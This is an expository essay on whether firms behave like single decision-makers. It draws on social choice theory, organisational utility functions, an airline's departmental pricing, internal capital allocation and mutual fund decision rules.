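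The sample is large, but the managers came from only three main business units, and the researchers measured hierarchy by unit. Any other difference between those units could therefore have produced the pattern. However, Reitzig and Maciejovsky found that hierarchy made no difference to which ideas managers judged useful locally, a decision they and their peers could carry out themselves. This makes it less likely that managers in units with steeper hierarchies simply disliked new ideas.

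The researchers ran a laboratory experiment to compare two explanations from psychology. One is that managers fear criticism for sending up a bad idea, and the other is that they lose interest when they have little control over what happens to a good one. In the experiment, 60 students screened ideas for one or two simulated superiors and shared in the firm's profit. Lack of control greatly reduced their willingness to pass ideas up, while fear of criticism seemed to matter little.

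The experiment, however, represented lack of control by charging students for every idea they sent up, as if each one brought administrative trouble. Students who paid this charge themselves no longer had quite the same objective as the firm. If sending up ideas brings real managers similar trouble, they may hold ideas back out of self-interest. The company's results would then be evidence against the assumption of a shared objective as well as the assumption of fixed behaviour.

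## Whether a divided organisation can have one utility function

When an organisation's members disagree, their joint decisions may not fit any utility function. If one utility function could describe those decisions, models of competition could still treat each firm as a single decision-maker, however its members voted and whatever they wanted.

### Choices that go round in a circle

Suppose three executives have to pick one country for a new factory, and they rank the candidates like this.

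| Executive | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brazil | India | Poland |
| 2 | India | Poland | Brazil |
| 3 | Poland | Brazil | India |

In majority votes, Brazil beats India by two to one, India beats Poland by two to one, and Poland beats Brazil by two to one. A utility function would have to give Brazil a higher number than India, India a higher one than Poland, and Poland a higher one than Brazil, which is impossible. If the executives vote on two countries and then put the winner against the third, the country left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the agenda chooses the country.

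Condorcet discovered this paradox in the 1780s. In 1950 Kenneth Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, asked whether some other way of combining people's rankings would avoid it. He proved that the difficulty is general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their modern form:

- The rule works for any rankings the members might have.
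- It always produces a ranking for the group, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
- If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No member is a dictator, whose strict preferences the group always shares.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.

When there are more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions.

The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow expected a group to have the properties of a person. Arrow replied that without a consistent ranking, a group's choices may depend on how it reaches them, as the executives' choice depends on the agenda. Buchanan's objection may be persuasive in a debate about democracy, but it does not support the assumption that an organisation can be treated as one consistent person (the unitary-actor assumption).

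But only some kinds of disagreement produce cycles. Suppose the same executives are choosing an advertising budget of $1 million, $2 million or $3 million. One wants to spend as much as possible, another as little as possible, and the third likes $2 million best and $3 million next. $2 million beats either alternative by two to one. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting gives a consistent ranking if the number of voters is odd and they all place the options on one common scale, each liking an option less the further it is in either direction from their own favourite. The group's first choice is then the median voter's favourite. The three countries can't be placed on such a scale, because nobody would rank the middle option last, and each country is one executive's last choice.

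Arrow also doubted that anyone could add up different people's utilities. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten leaves that person's choices unchanged, but those utilities would then dominate any total. Ng defends comparing utilities between people in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, using Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness a person can perceive.

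### Averaging the members' utilities

Csaszar and Eklund describe marketing research that models a group's utility function as the average of its members' utility functions. Researchers have used this method for committees choosing supplies and for families choosing a holiday, sometimes giving parents more weight than children.

A well-known theorem supports averaging. As Mongin and Pivato (2018) point out, the natural reading of Arrow's framework leaves no room for uncertainty about the options. John Harsanyi brought uncertainty in with two papers in the 1950s. Suppose that the members and the group all choose between lotteries by their average utility, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' functions, plus a constant:

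$$u_0=a_1u_1+a_2u_2+\dots+a_Nu_N+b$$

Mongin (1994) calls Harsanyi's theorem one of the most fascinating results of early social choice theory. According to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Harsanyi also suggested a stronger version of the unanimity condition. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, shows that if the group goes against its members' unanimous preferences only slightly, its utility function is still close to a weighted sum of their utility functions.

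Csaszar and Eklund object that averaging ignores the decision rule. A firm that switches from polyarchy to unanimity will make different choices, even though the average of its members' utilities stays the same. They also find it unclear what real process would correspond to averaging, although they concede in a note that some aggregation structure probably does.

Bargaining over money is one process that might justify averaging. Members who value everything in money and can freely pay each other will pick the option with the highest total value, whatever the formal decision rule, as the two partners did when they settled on the boom plan. Averaging may therefore suit a partnership that settles disputes with payments better than a committee that only votes.

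### From utilities to votes and back again

Csaszar and Eklund combine the members' votes instead of their utilities. They turn each member's utility into a probability of approval, combine the probabilities according to the decision rule, and work out what utility function would lead one person to approve projects at the same rate as the organisation.

In their model, a member's utility for a project has a fixed part, *u*, and a random error that represents inconsistent judgement. The member approves if the total is above zero. The errors follow the logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve but has simpler formulas. The probability of approval is

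$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

A member's utility, *u*, is the natural logarithm of the odds of approval, *s*/(1 − *s*). A member with a utility of 0 therefore approves half the time, and one with a utility of 2 approves 88% of the time.

Take two members, A and B, whose errors are independent. Under polyarchy, the firm rejects a project with probability

$$1-s_{\text{polyarchy}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{u_A}}\times\frac{1}{1+e^{u_B}}$$

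The odds of approval are one divided by this probability, minus one. Multiplying out the brackets gives *e*<sup>*u<sub>A</sub>*</sup> + *e*<sup>*u<sub>B</sub>*</sup> + *e*<sup>*u<sub>A</sub>*+*u<sub>B</sub>*</sup>, and the logarithm of these odds is the firm's utility:

$$u_{\text{polyarchy}}=\log\left(e^{u_A}+e^{u_B}+e^{u_A+u_B}\right)$$

For unanimity, the same steps with approval and rejection swapped give

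$$u_{\text{unanimity}}=-\log\left(e^{-u_A}+e^{-u_B}+e^{-(u_A+u_B)}\right)$$

Exponentials grow so fast that the largest of the three terms is usually much larger than the other two. The polyarchy function is therefore close to the highest of *u<sub>A</sub>*, *u<sub>B</sub>* and *u<sub>A</sub>* + *u<sub>B</sub>*, and the unanimity function is close to the lowest. The error is at most log 3, or about 1.1.

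Under unanimity, the lower of *u<sub>A</sub>* and *u<sub>B</sub>* matters because the less keen member is more likely to block a project. The sum matters when both members dislike a project. If A would approve it one time in 100 and B one time in 1,000, they will both approve it one time in 100,000. Multiplying small probabilities amounts to adding negative utilities, so the firm opposes the project more strongly than either member does. Csaszar and Eklund describe the sum as the utility of an extra, "synthetic" member.

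Their main example has *u<sub>A</sub>* = 5 + *x* and *u<sub>B</sub>* = −5 + 3*x*, where *x* is the project's outcome.

| Outcome *x* | *u<sub>A</sub>* | *u<sub>B</sub>* | *u<sub>A</sub>* + *u<sub>B</sub>* | Unanimity | Polyarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −5 | −35 | −40 | −40 | −5 |
| 0 | 5 | −5 | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| 4 | 9 | 7 | 16 | 6.9 | 16 |
| 10 | 15 | 25 | 40 | 15 | 40 |

Each member's utility rises at a constant rate, so each is risk-neutral, but the rate at which the firm's utility rises varies. Under unanimity, it rises by 4 for each extra unit of *x* when outcomes are very bad, but by only 1 when they are good. Losses therefore count for more than gains, as they do for a risk-averse person, while polyarchy has the opposite effect.

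Csaszar and Eklund apply the two functions to a bet that pays either 10 or −10. If *p* is the probability of winning, the firm is indifferent to the bet when its average utility is zero:

$$\text{Unanimity: } 15p-40(1-p)=0,\qquad \text{Polyarchy: } 40p-5(1-p)=0$$

To take the bet, the firm needs at least a 73% chance of winning under unanimity, but only 11% under polyarchy. At even odds, the bet is equivalent to a certain loss of 2.5 under unanimity and a certain gain of 4.4 under polyarchy.

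The contrast grows with the number of members. If all *N* members have the utility function *u* = *x*, the unanimity function is close to *Nx* for large losses but changes little for large gains. Csaszar and Eklund suggest testing whether larger management teams become more cautious under unanimity and bolder under polyarchy.

### Members who want opposite things

The members in that example agree that a higher *x* is better. Csaszar and Eklund also consider an academic department where member A likes empirical researchers and member B likes theorists. Here *x* runs from pure theorist to pure empiricist, and the members' utility functions are *u<sub>A</sub>* = 1 + *x* and *u<sub>B</sub>* = −1 − 0.5*x*.

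If both must approve a hire, candidates near the middle do best, but even they have only about a 20% chance. The formulas give a strong empiricist (*x* = 5) about 3% and a strong theorist (*x* = −5) about 1.5%. Neither member likes moderates best, but an outsider might conclude that the department likes moderates and is very choosy. If one approval is enough, the strong empiricist is almost certain to be hired, the strong theorist has an 82% chance, and candidates near the middle do worst, at about 63%.

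Csaszar and Eklund see this as a way to reconcile Cyert and March's view of the firm as a coalition of conflicting interests with the idea that a firm has a goal. The function shows what the conflict produces under a given rule, but it leaves out the bargaining that Cyert and March thought shaped the goals, such as a promise to hire a theorist this year and an empiricist the next.

### Putting the functions into models of competition and pay

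Csaszar and Eklund then replace the usual risk-neutral firm in two standard models. One is a version of Cournot's model in which firms choose output before they know how strong demand will be. On average, the price is 10 minus half the total output, and each unit costs 1 to make. Two risk-neutral firms would produce 6 units each. Firms produce less than that under unanimity and more under polyarchy.

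Total profit in this market is highest when each firm makes 4.5 units, so two cautious firms can earn more than two bold ones. Csaszar and Eklund suggest that competition could still push firms towards bolder decision rules, because a firm that expands takes sales from its rival.

In the other model, a firm hires a risk-averse supplier or employee and pays them a fixed sum plus an amount for each unit of output. Output depends on effort and luck. A firm under unanimity offers the largest fixed sum and the highest rate per unit, and gets the most effort, because low output would reduce its utility sharply. A firm under polyarchy pays less and accepts the risk of low output.

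### Almost any behaviour has a utility function

From results like these, Csaszar and Eklund conclude that a researcher with the right utility function can analyse an organisation as if it were a unitary actor. The existence of the function is weak support for this. The formula that turns approval rates into utilities,

$$u=\log\frac{s}{1-s},$$

works for any probability strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose a firm approves 60% of projects worth $1 million, 40% of those worth $2 million and 60% of those worth $3 million. Its utilities are 0.41, −0.41 and 0.41. A firm that decides everything by tossing a coin has a utility function too, which is zero for every project. No record of approvals could show that a firm lacks such a function, unless it always or never approved some kind of project.

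The method makes a testable prediction at an earlier step, when it derives the firm's approval rate from the members' separate rates and the decision rule. But screening models already make that prediction. For a yes-or-no decision on a project of a given value, the utility function and the screening function contain the same information. The utility function adds something only if it also predicts other choices, such as choices between risks.

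### A bet that both members would accept

The figures of 73% and 11% assume that the firm judges a bet as one person with its utility function would. Csaszar and Eklund do not compare this with what would happen if A and B each weighed up the whole bet and then voted, but their example contains everything needed to do so. Leaving out the random errors, the members' average utilities are

$$\text{A: } 5+10p-10(1-p)=20p-5$$

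$$\text{B: } -5+3\big[10p-10(1-p)\big]=60p-35$$

A accepts the bet if the chance of winning is at least 25%, and B accepts it if the chance is at least 58%. The firm therefore requires a chance of at least 58% if both must agree (unanimity), and at least 25% if either can accept the bet alone (polyarchy).

| How the firm judges the bet | Chance of winning needed under unanimity | Chance of winning needed under polyarchy |
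|---|---|---|
| As one person with the organisational utility function | 73% | 11% |
| Each member weighs the whole bet, then votes | 58% | 25% |
| As one person with the average of the members' utilities | 50% | 50% |

Unanimity is more cautious than polyarchy in both of the first two rows, so the method affects the size of the effect but not its direction. If the chance of winning is 65%, the bet has an average utility of 8 for A and 4 for B, and even with random errors they will both approve it about 98% of the time. Under the organisational utility function, the same bet has an average utility of −4.25, and a person with that utility would approve it about 1% of the time.

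By Harsanyi's theorem, if the firm chose between bets by expected utility and never went against a unanimous preference, its utility function would be a weighted sum of the members' functions. If the weights were positive, the firm's required chance of winning would lie between 25% and 58%. Since 73% and 11% are outside that range, the functions that produced them must sometimes conflict with what both members want.

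The conflict is even clearer when all members have the same utility function. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) notes that, by Harsanyi's theorem, the group must then have that function too. But if A and B both have *u* = *x*, the unanimity function requires about a 68% chance of winning to accept a bet to win or lose 10, while each of them would accept 50%.

That 68% also depends on the assumed shape of the random errors. If they were normally distributed with the same spread, the figure would be about 60%. Approval data would rarely show which shape is right, because that depends on extremely unlikely events. In the main example, a utility of −40 means the firm would approve a sure loss of 10 about once in 200 quadrillion votes. The 73% figure relies on that rate, which no one could measure.

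The results on competition and pay have the same weakness. A and B are both risk-neutral about profit, so if they chose an output together, both would want the one with the highest average profit. They would therefore make the same choice as the risk-neutral firm, whichever decision rule they used. They would also agree on the supplier's contract. Unanimity and polyarchy give different results because the model applies the organisational function to each possible profit, as if A and B could vote on a profit after learning what it was.

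A researcher can avoid this mistake by taking each member's average utility for the whole bet, converting it into a probability that the member approves, and then combining the probabilities. The result correctly describes how the members would vote on that bet. But the researcher has to start again from the members' utilities for every new bet, which loses much of the convenience of a single function.

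### More than two options

Csaszar and Eklund respond to Arrow's theorem by saying that it rules out an optimal aggregation structure, whereas they describe actual ones. This only partly answers Arrow, who asked whether a group's choices can be as consistent as a person's. Majority voting is an actual structure, and it sometimes produces inconsistent choices.

A better defence of their method is that it deals with accept-or-reject decisions. Arrow's theorem applies only when there are more than two options, and preferences between funding a project and not funding it cannot form a cycle. If the firm considers several projects one at a time, each has its own probability of approval, and the researcher can rank the projects by that probability.

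The ranking may still fail to predict what happens when projects compete. Suppose each of the three executives has a utility of 6 for their first-choice country, 3 for their second and 0 for their third. Each country is one executive's first choice, another's second and another's third, so all three countries have the same probability of approval and the same organisational utility. A single person with that utility function would be indifferent between Brazil and India, but the executives would choose Brazil by two votes to one, apart from occasional errors.

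Requiring unanimity can also produce preferences that no utility function can represent. Suppose one of two executives ranks three countries, from best to worst, Poland, Brazil, India, and the other ranks them India, Poland, Brazil. Both prefer Poland to Brazil, but they disagree about the other pairs. If the firm treats disagreement as a tie, India ties with both Poland and Brazil. A utility function would then have to give all three countries the same number, even though the firm prefers Poland to Brazil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Allan Gibbard's proof that any rule that allows such ties but meets Arrow's other conditions gives each member of some group a veto.

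An investment committee that considers one start-up at a time may rarely face this difficulty. It matters more in the strategy models that Csaszar and Eklund hope to improve, where firms choose one output, position or set of policies from many.

They have a more convincing reply to the objection about comparing people's utilities. Their formulas do compare A's numbers with B's, but both sets of numbers measure how reliably someone approves. A utility of 2 means an 88% chance of a yes, whoever is voting. This scale resembles Edgeworth's unit, which also depends on what people can tell apart. The scale is enough for predicting votes, but it does not show who cares more. Someone with mild but steady preferences will have a steeper utility function than someone with strong preferences but erratic judgement.

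Approval probabilities also carry more information than the rankings Arrow allowed. *Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* argues that the most promising way around Arrow's theorem is to use richer information, including comparisons between people.

### Votes that depend on the rule

Unlike most screening models, the method lets members want different things. But it still assumes that each member's probability of approval stays the same when the decision rule changes, and in the start-up experiments that probability changed. The MBA students' utility for a typical company, calculated with Csaszar and Eklund's formula, was about half a unit lower under the one-vote rule than under the two-vote rule, although the company and its value to the team were the same.

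How serious this is depends on why members disagree. When there are only two options, a member who knows exactly what a project is worth to them has no reason to vote against their own preference. The bonus-seeking heads of sales and production had this knowledge, so each voted the same way under both rules, unlike the heads who shared an objective.

Fixed approval rates are therefore safest when members have separate interests and know what those interests are. In Csaszar and Eklund's model, however, members see a project's outcome imperfectly. If A's approval suggests that the outcome is good, B should take that into account, as a strategic voter would.

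### Tests, extensions and AI members

Csaszar and Eklund acknowledge that their model is static, so it leaves out learning and strategic adaptation. They list structures for others to study, including majority voting, delegation and rules that give a chief executive a veto or extra weight. They assume members make independent errors, and note that relaxing this assumption would change the algebra.

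They also propose treating an AI system as another member, with its own utility function and pattern of errors. They advise firms to use the system's behaviour to check what it is really optimising, because its aims might differ from the firm's or be hard for its designers to see. A firm would also have to choose the system's role. The system would make the firm more cautious as a gatekeeper, whose approval every project needs, and bolder as a spotter, whose approval alone is enough. The formulas for independent errors would not apply if the human members read the system's recommendation before voting.

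Csaszar and Eklund suggest a laboratory test with people. Researchers would measure the utility functions of a group's members and check whether the group's function matches the prediction. If the group votes only on projects with known values, the experiment will test how the votes combine but not whether the function predicts choices between risks. Researchers could test that by adding bets on which the two calculations disagree, such as the one with a 65% chance of winning. They would also need to measure each member under more than one decision rule to find out whether the members' functions stay the same.

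## Whether real firms behave like one decision-maker

A laboratory group can show how votes combine, but many firms make decisions without anything like a vote. At a large airline, for example, one department lists the fares the airline may charge, another forecasts demand, and a program uses both to decide how many seats to sell at each fare, so no single person or department sets the price of a seat. Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues (2024), in *Organizational Structure and Pricing*, studied this process using one large US airline's internal records and found that a model of the airline as a single decision-maker does not describe its prices well.

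The airline, which chose to remain anonymous, gave the researchers two years of data on nearly 300,000 flights and 470 domestic routes. They could see bookings, searches on the airline's website, each department's decisions and the program's code. The detailed figures below come from the January 2023 revision of the working paper (Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues, 2021) and may differ from the published ones.

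### How the airline arrives at a fare

At an airline, the network planning department chooses the routes and the number of flights and seats. The pricing department sets a menu of fares for each route, with conditions such as booking at least 14 days ahead. The revenue management department forecasts how many people will want to fly at each price. Job advertisements show that all the major US airlines divide the work this way, as do many hotel, cruise and car rental companies.

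The program builds on a rule that Ken Littlewood of the British airline BOAC devised in 1972. Suppose an aircraft has 100 seats, holidaymakers book early and pay $100, and business travellers book late and pay $300. The airline should keep a seat for a business traveller as long as the chance of selling it to one is more than 100/300, or one-third. If the number of business travellers is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 60, the airline should keep 40 seats for them and sell up to 60 at $100.

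The airline's program extends this rule to a long menu of fares, using several shortcuts. It treats future demand as if it will all arrive at once, and it recalculates every day without accounting for later recalculations. It prices each flight separately, ignoring the airline's other flights on the same route and rivals' fares. If a flight has plenty of empty seats, the program offers the lowest fare on the menu, even when a higher one would earn more. Solving the full problem is infeasible because even for the smallest flights, a simplified version of the joint choice of fares and seats has more than 10<sup>1000</sup> possible answers.

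### Forecasts that are wrong on purpose

Demand is inelastic if raising the price by 10% drives away fewer than 10% of the customers. A seller with seats to spare should then charge more, because revenue will rise. According to the revenue management department's own demand models, demand at the lowest fare on the menu was inelastic 98% of the time. The program was therefore likely to sell many seats too cheaply.

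The department's analysts control the forecasts but not the menu, and all of them adjust the forecasts upwards. The forecasts exceeded actual bookings by 15% on average, with the gap shrinking from nearly 25% early on to 8% close to departure. In the 100-seat example, a forecast 15% too high would put the largest possible number of business travellers at 69 instead of 60. The program would then keep back 46 seats instead of 40, so fewer people would get the $100 fare. Even with the inflated forecasts, 38% of the airline's flights had prices in the inelastic range.

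Unlike the managers in the two-division firm, who exaggerated to gain at each other's expense, these analysts exaggerate to make up for a program's faults, and the airline benefits. Someone who saw only the false forecasts could easily take them as evidence of a conflict inside the airline.

Hortaçsu and colleagues then simulated what would happen if one department changed its behaviour and the other did not. If the pricing department removed every fare that the demand models put in the inelastic range, revenue would fall by about 5% and the number of tickets sold by nearly a quarter. Revenue would also fall if the analysts made their forecasts more accurate. Inflating the forecasts further would raise revenue, but even an increase of more than 50% would add less than 1%. The researchers suspect that analysts don't do this because the airline also judges them on accuracy. If so, this conflict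 of interest costs the airline less than 1% of its revenue.

The 2023 draft describes the airline's prices as an equilibrium of a "team-theoretic game". In Marschak and Radner's terms, the departments' plan is person-by-person optimal, or close to it, but not necessarily the best possible. The researchers could not compute the best combination of menus and forecasts. They tested only one alternative for the pricing department and one kind of adjustment for the analysts, so either department might have had a better, untested option.

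### What a single optimiser would charge

To work out what one well-informed seller would charge, the researchers had to know how travellers respond to fares. They studied 39 routes where no other airline flew nonstop. In their model, business and leisure travellers arrive at random, at rates estimated from website searches and scaled up to include people who book elsewhere. Each traveller then chooses a flight or chooses not to fly, depending on the fare, the time of day, the day of the week and the season.

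Fares go up when a flight is popular, so simply comparing fares with bookings would be misleading. The researchers therefore looked for fare changes that had other causes. For instance, when many people book connections through a hub airport, they fill seats on flights into the hub and push up those fares, without making the hub city more attractive to people whose journey ends there. Using such changes, the researchers estimated an average price elasticity of about 1, meaning that a 10% rise in fares would lose about 10% of bookings.

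They then simulated a single seller who knew these preferences, accounted for travellers switching between the airline's flights, and planned for later price changes. They could do this only for routes with one or two flights a day. In the table, each outcome equals 100 under the airline's actual practice. Travellers' surplus is what they would have been willing to pay minus what they paid.

| Outcome | Airline's actual practice | Single optimising seller |
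|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 114 |
| Tickets sold | 100 | 98 |
| Leisure travellers' surplus | 100 | 108 |
| Business travellers' surplus | 100 | 77 |
| Total welfare (airline and travellers) | 100 | 94 |

The single seller would charge less than the airline does early on and more just before departure. Leisure travellers, who tend to book early, would gain, but business travellers would lose much more, because the airline's internal difficulties now protect them from its market power. As the published article also finds, a rational single decision-maker would leave the airline and its customers worse off in total.

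The simulated seller also has a better model of demand and does not use the airline's program, so the 14% difference in revenue does not measure the cost of separate departments alone. If one person ran the whole airline with the existing program, it would probably still lose much of that revenue. The researchers treat the difference as a lower bound on what it would cost the airline to reorganise and solve the full pricing problem, assuming the airline would already have done so if the cost were lower.

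### How the wrong model misjudges customers

Economists often work backwards from a firm's prices to its customers' preferences. In the simplest case, a seller who maximises profit sets the price *p* so that

$$\frac{p-c}{p}=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

where *ε* is the size of the price elasticity and *c* is the cost of selling one more seat, including the chance to sell it later for more. If the fare is $200 and this cost is $150, the left-hand side is 1/4, so the elasticity must be 4. But if a program with known faults produced the fare, the formula will still give an answer, and the answer may be wrong.

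When the researchers re-estimated demand assuming the airline was a single optimiser, they got an average elasticity of about 4 instead of about 1. By that estimate, a 10% fare rise would lose about 40% of bookings. The assumption overstates elasticity because an optimiser would never set a price where demand is inelastic. A researcher who assumes the airline is optimising therefore has to conclude that demand is elastic at every price it sets, even where it is not.

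Travellers then seem more willing to give up a flight than they really are, and their surplus looks too small. The airline also seems to have less market power, or ability to hold its price above its cost. Hortaçsu and colleagues warn in the published article that the same mistake could bias estimates of welfare and market power wherever firms split up their pricing decisions.

### Which assumption the airline contradicts

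The study is strong evidence against treating this airline as a rational unitary actor. Giving the single actor a different utility function, as Csaszar and Eklund propose, would not obviously help, because it is hard to think of an aim that would lead a single actor to price the morning flight as if the afternoon flight did not exist.

The team-theoretic assumption holds up better than the unitary-actor assumption. The departments know different things and control different decisions, and the measures the airline uses to judge them mostly favour higher revenue. This evidence is weaker than the evidence against the unitary actor, because the researchers looked at performance measures and simulated revenue, not at what the employees wanted. The departments also fall short of an ideal team. For example, the pricing department does not use the demand models that another department maintains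 when it draws up its menus.

### Who gets the money to invest

Division heads who compete for head office's money have an obvious reason to disagree. *The Cost of Diversity* (Rajan, Servaes and Zingales, 2000) models power struggles between the divisions of a diversified firm. In the model, money moves from divisions with poor opportunities to those with good ones if the divisions have similar resources and opportunities, but it can flow towards the least efficient division if these differ greatly.

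Rajan and colleagues tested the model on diversified US firms between 1979 and 1993. They found that these firms misallocated investment, and did so more when their divisions' opportunities differed more. Firms that misallocated more also had lower market values relative to comparable businesses. *The Diversification Discount and Inefficient Investment*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, puts the average discount at 9.6% compared with firms in a single line of business.

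A team with poor information could produce some of the same pattern. Suppose head office has $10 million to invest in two divisions, one returning 12% and the other 8%. If it cannot tell which is which and splits the money evenly, it earns $1 million, whereas investing everything in the better division would have earned $1.2 million. If the returns are 18% and 2%, an even split still earns $1 million, but the better division would have earned $1.8 million. The loss grows with the difference between the divisions' returns, even though nobody is competing for the money.

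However, an uninformed team would not consistently favour the weaker division. A selfish chief executive is not a good explanation for that either. *The dark side of internal capital markets* points out that chief executives would have to get more personal benefit from weak divisions than from strong ones, which seems implausible, so it looks for the cause in division managers' incentives. The low market values are harder to interpret, because a struggling firm may diversify in the hope of finding something better, in which case its value would have been low anyway.

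For *Divisional managers and internal capital markets* (2013), Duchin and Sosyura collected data by hand on division managers at large US firms in the S&P 500. Managers with social connections to the chief executive received more capital, and these connections mattered more than seniority or a seat on the board.

The chief executive may give friends' divisions more money as a favour, or because he or she knows more about those divisions or finds friends' forecasts easier to judge, or both. Duchin and Sosyura compared different kinds of firm to separate these explanations. In firms with weak governance, connections were associated with less efficient investment and lower firm value, as favouritism would predict. In firms where head office had the most trouble learning about its divisions, connections were associated with better investment, which suggests that they helped head office get useful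 information. Each explanation seems to be right for some firms. Connections also affected who became a division manager, so some of the extra money may reflect which divisions the chief executive's friends were chosen to run.

*Opening the Black Box* (Glaser, Lopez-de-Silanes and Sautner, 2013) uses five years of planned and actual capital allocations from a conglomerate with 22 business units. *Capital allocation and delegation of decision-making authority within firms* (Graham, Harvey and Puri, 2015) reports that the conglomerate's powerful or well-connected managers received a disproportionate share of unexpected cash. Project quality alone is unlikely to explain this, because extra cash does not improve anyone's projects. But powerful managers may also run the units with the most good projects waiting for money.

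Graham and colleagues asked executives how their firms divide up capital. Their anonymous survey covered more than 1,000 chief executives and 500 chief financial officers in the United States, and about 800 executives in Europe and Asia. The table shows the share who rated each factor 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of importance. Net present value is what a project's future cash is worth today, minus its cost.

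| Factor | US chief executives | US finance chiefs | Chief executives elsewhere | Finance chiefs elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by net present value | 79% | 70% | 76% | 70% |
| Division manager's reputation | 71% | 66% | 61% | 64% |
| Senior management's gut feel | 48% | 37% | 38% | 36% |
| Corporate politics | 10% | 23% | 18% | 36% |
| Even balance between divisions | 7% | 6% | 14% | 18% |

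Most executives described making decisions much as a single profit-seeker would. But finance chiefs were about twice as likely as chief executives to say that politics mattered. The chief executives may be less willing to admit it, or may not notice the politics in decisions they make themselves. The two groups may also work at different kinds of firm.

The importance of reputation does not clearly support either side. The survey defined it as a record of delivering on earlier projects, and even a loyal team would use such a record to decide whose forecasts to trust. Graham and colleagues warn that surveys may measure what executives believe rather than what they do, and that some executives may give the answers they think researchers want. About 88% of the US firms in the sample were private, so the answers may not describe large listed companies.

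### Stock-picking by committee

Mutual funds are a good place to test the screening model because researchers can see which stocks a fund turned down. In most firms, rejected projects leave no record. *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) was the first large test of Sah and Stiglitz's theory, using 153,457 stock purchases by 609 US funds between late 2004 and early 2007.

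Csaszar worked out each fund's decision rule from descriptions by the research firm Morningstar. Some funds had one manager. In others, several managers decided together, which Csaszar treated as unanimity, or each could buy stocks independently, which is called polyarchy. A research assistant classified the funds separately and agreed with Csaszar on 96% of them.

A fund made an error of omission if it passed over a stock that later did better than the average of those it usually chose from, and an error of commission if it bought one that did worse than that average. Csaszar took the size of the errors into account and compared each fund with 100,000 random portfolios drawn from the same list of stocks. In the table, a lower score means fewer or smaller errors.

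| | Unanimity | One manager | Polyarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of funds | 233 | 324 | 52 |
| Stocks bought per quarter | 15.9 | 15.3 | 26.1 |
| Errors of omission (score) | −0.12 | −0.17 | −0.28 |
| Errors of commission (score) | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.28 |

All three differences between unanimity and polyarchy were in the direction the theory predicts, and they held after adjustment for fund size, risk and type. Funds with one manager fell between the other two groups on both kinds of error, but those differences were too small to be sure of.

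The effects on errors were modest. The decision rule and all the adjustments together explained at most about 2% of the variation between funds, which is not surprising because luck matters so much in stock-picking. The two kinds of error also offset each other, so no rule produced fewer errors overall.

Nobody assigned the decision rules at random, so the polyarchies may have attracted bolder managers. Csaszar replies that bolder managers should also sell differently, yet the decision rule had no measurable effect on mistakes in selling stocks. But the fund managers Csaszar interviewed said that sales were semi-automatic, and a manager's boldness would not affect an automatic sale. Some of the polyarchies also divide their money between advisers who each fill a separate portfolio. Three advisers who pick ten stocks each will buy a lot of stocks even if no two of them consider the same one.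 This could explain the number of purchases more easily than the errors, since Csaszar compared each fund with random portfolios of the same size.

The test supports the screening model but is little evidence that the managers share an objective. In the product example, the firm funds more products under polyarchy than under unanimity, whether the heads share an aim or follow their bonuses. Csaszar argues, however, that fund managers mainly want to beat a benchmark, and that the two kinds of error are equally harmful to that aim. If so, a shared objective is more plausible in a fund than in most firms.

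### Telling information, coordination and interests apart

Garicano and Rayo write that people fail to act together either because they do not want to or because they do not know how. In the second case, a decision-maker may lack a fact, or each person's decision may be sensible alone but not fit with the others. A researcher who sees only a firm's results will find these causes hard to distinguish.

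In the product example, the firm uses polyarchy. An experiment would need to vary whether the heads receive a divisional bonus or a share of the firm's profit, and whether each head sees both numbers or only their own. The table gives the firm's average profit per decision, in millions of dollars.

| How the firm pays the heads | Each head knows one number | Both heads know both numbers |
|---|---|---|
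| Bonus for their own division | 2.89 | 2.89 |
| Share of the firm's profit | 3.33 | 3.56 |

If the heads act to maximise their bonuses, sharing the numbers doesn't help the firm, because each head already knows the only number that affects their pay. An experiment that only shared the numbers would therefore show no benefit, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the heads already knew enough. Changing only the pay would reveal the conflict of interest but not the value of the missing information.

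Neither change would be sure to fix a pure coordination failure, such as two heads who always vote no under a unanimity rule. A researcher can find this problem only by changing both heads' behaviour at once.

The airline study comes close to this test, because the researchers had the program's code and could simulate changes by each department. They found that changes by one department gained little or nothing, and that any loss from the analysts' concern with accuracy was small. They could not tell how much of the missing 14% came from poor coordination and how much from the program or the demand models, because their simulated single seller replaced all three at once. Simulating the same departments with a better program would help to separate these causes.

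The studies of capital allocation can distinguish the effects of interests from those of information only where the two predict different things, as they do for connected managers in firms with weak governance. The studies of airline safety and French manufacturers' objectives had the same problem, because a single worried or overworked manager could have produced their results. Csaszar's data separate the effect of the decision rule from the effect of the number of managers, since unanimity and polyarchy funds both have several managers. To learn whether those managers share an aim, a researcher would also need to know how each fund pays them and whether they buy different stocks when their pay changes but the rule doesn't.
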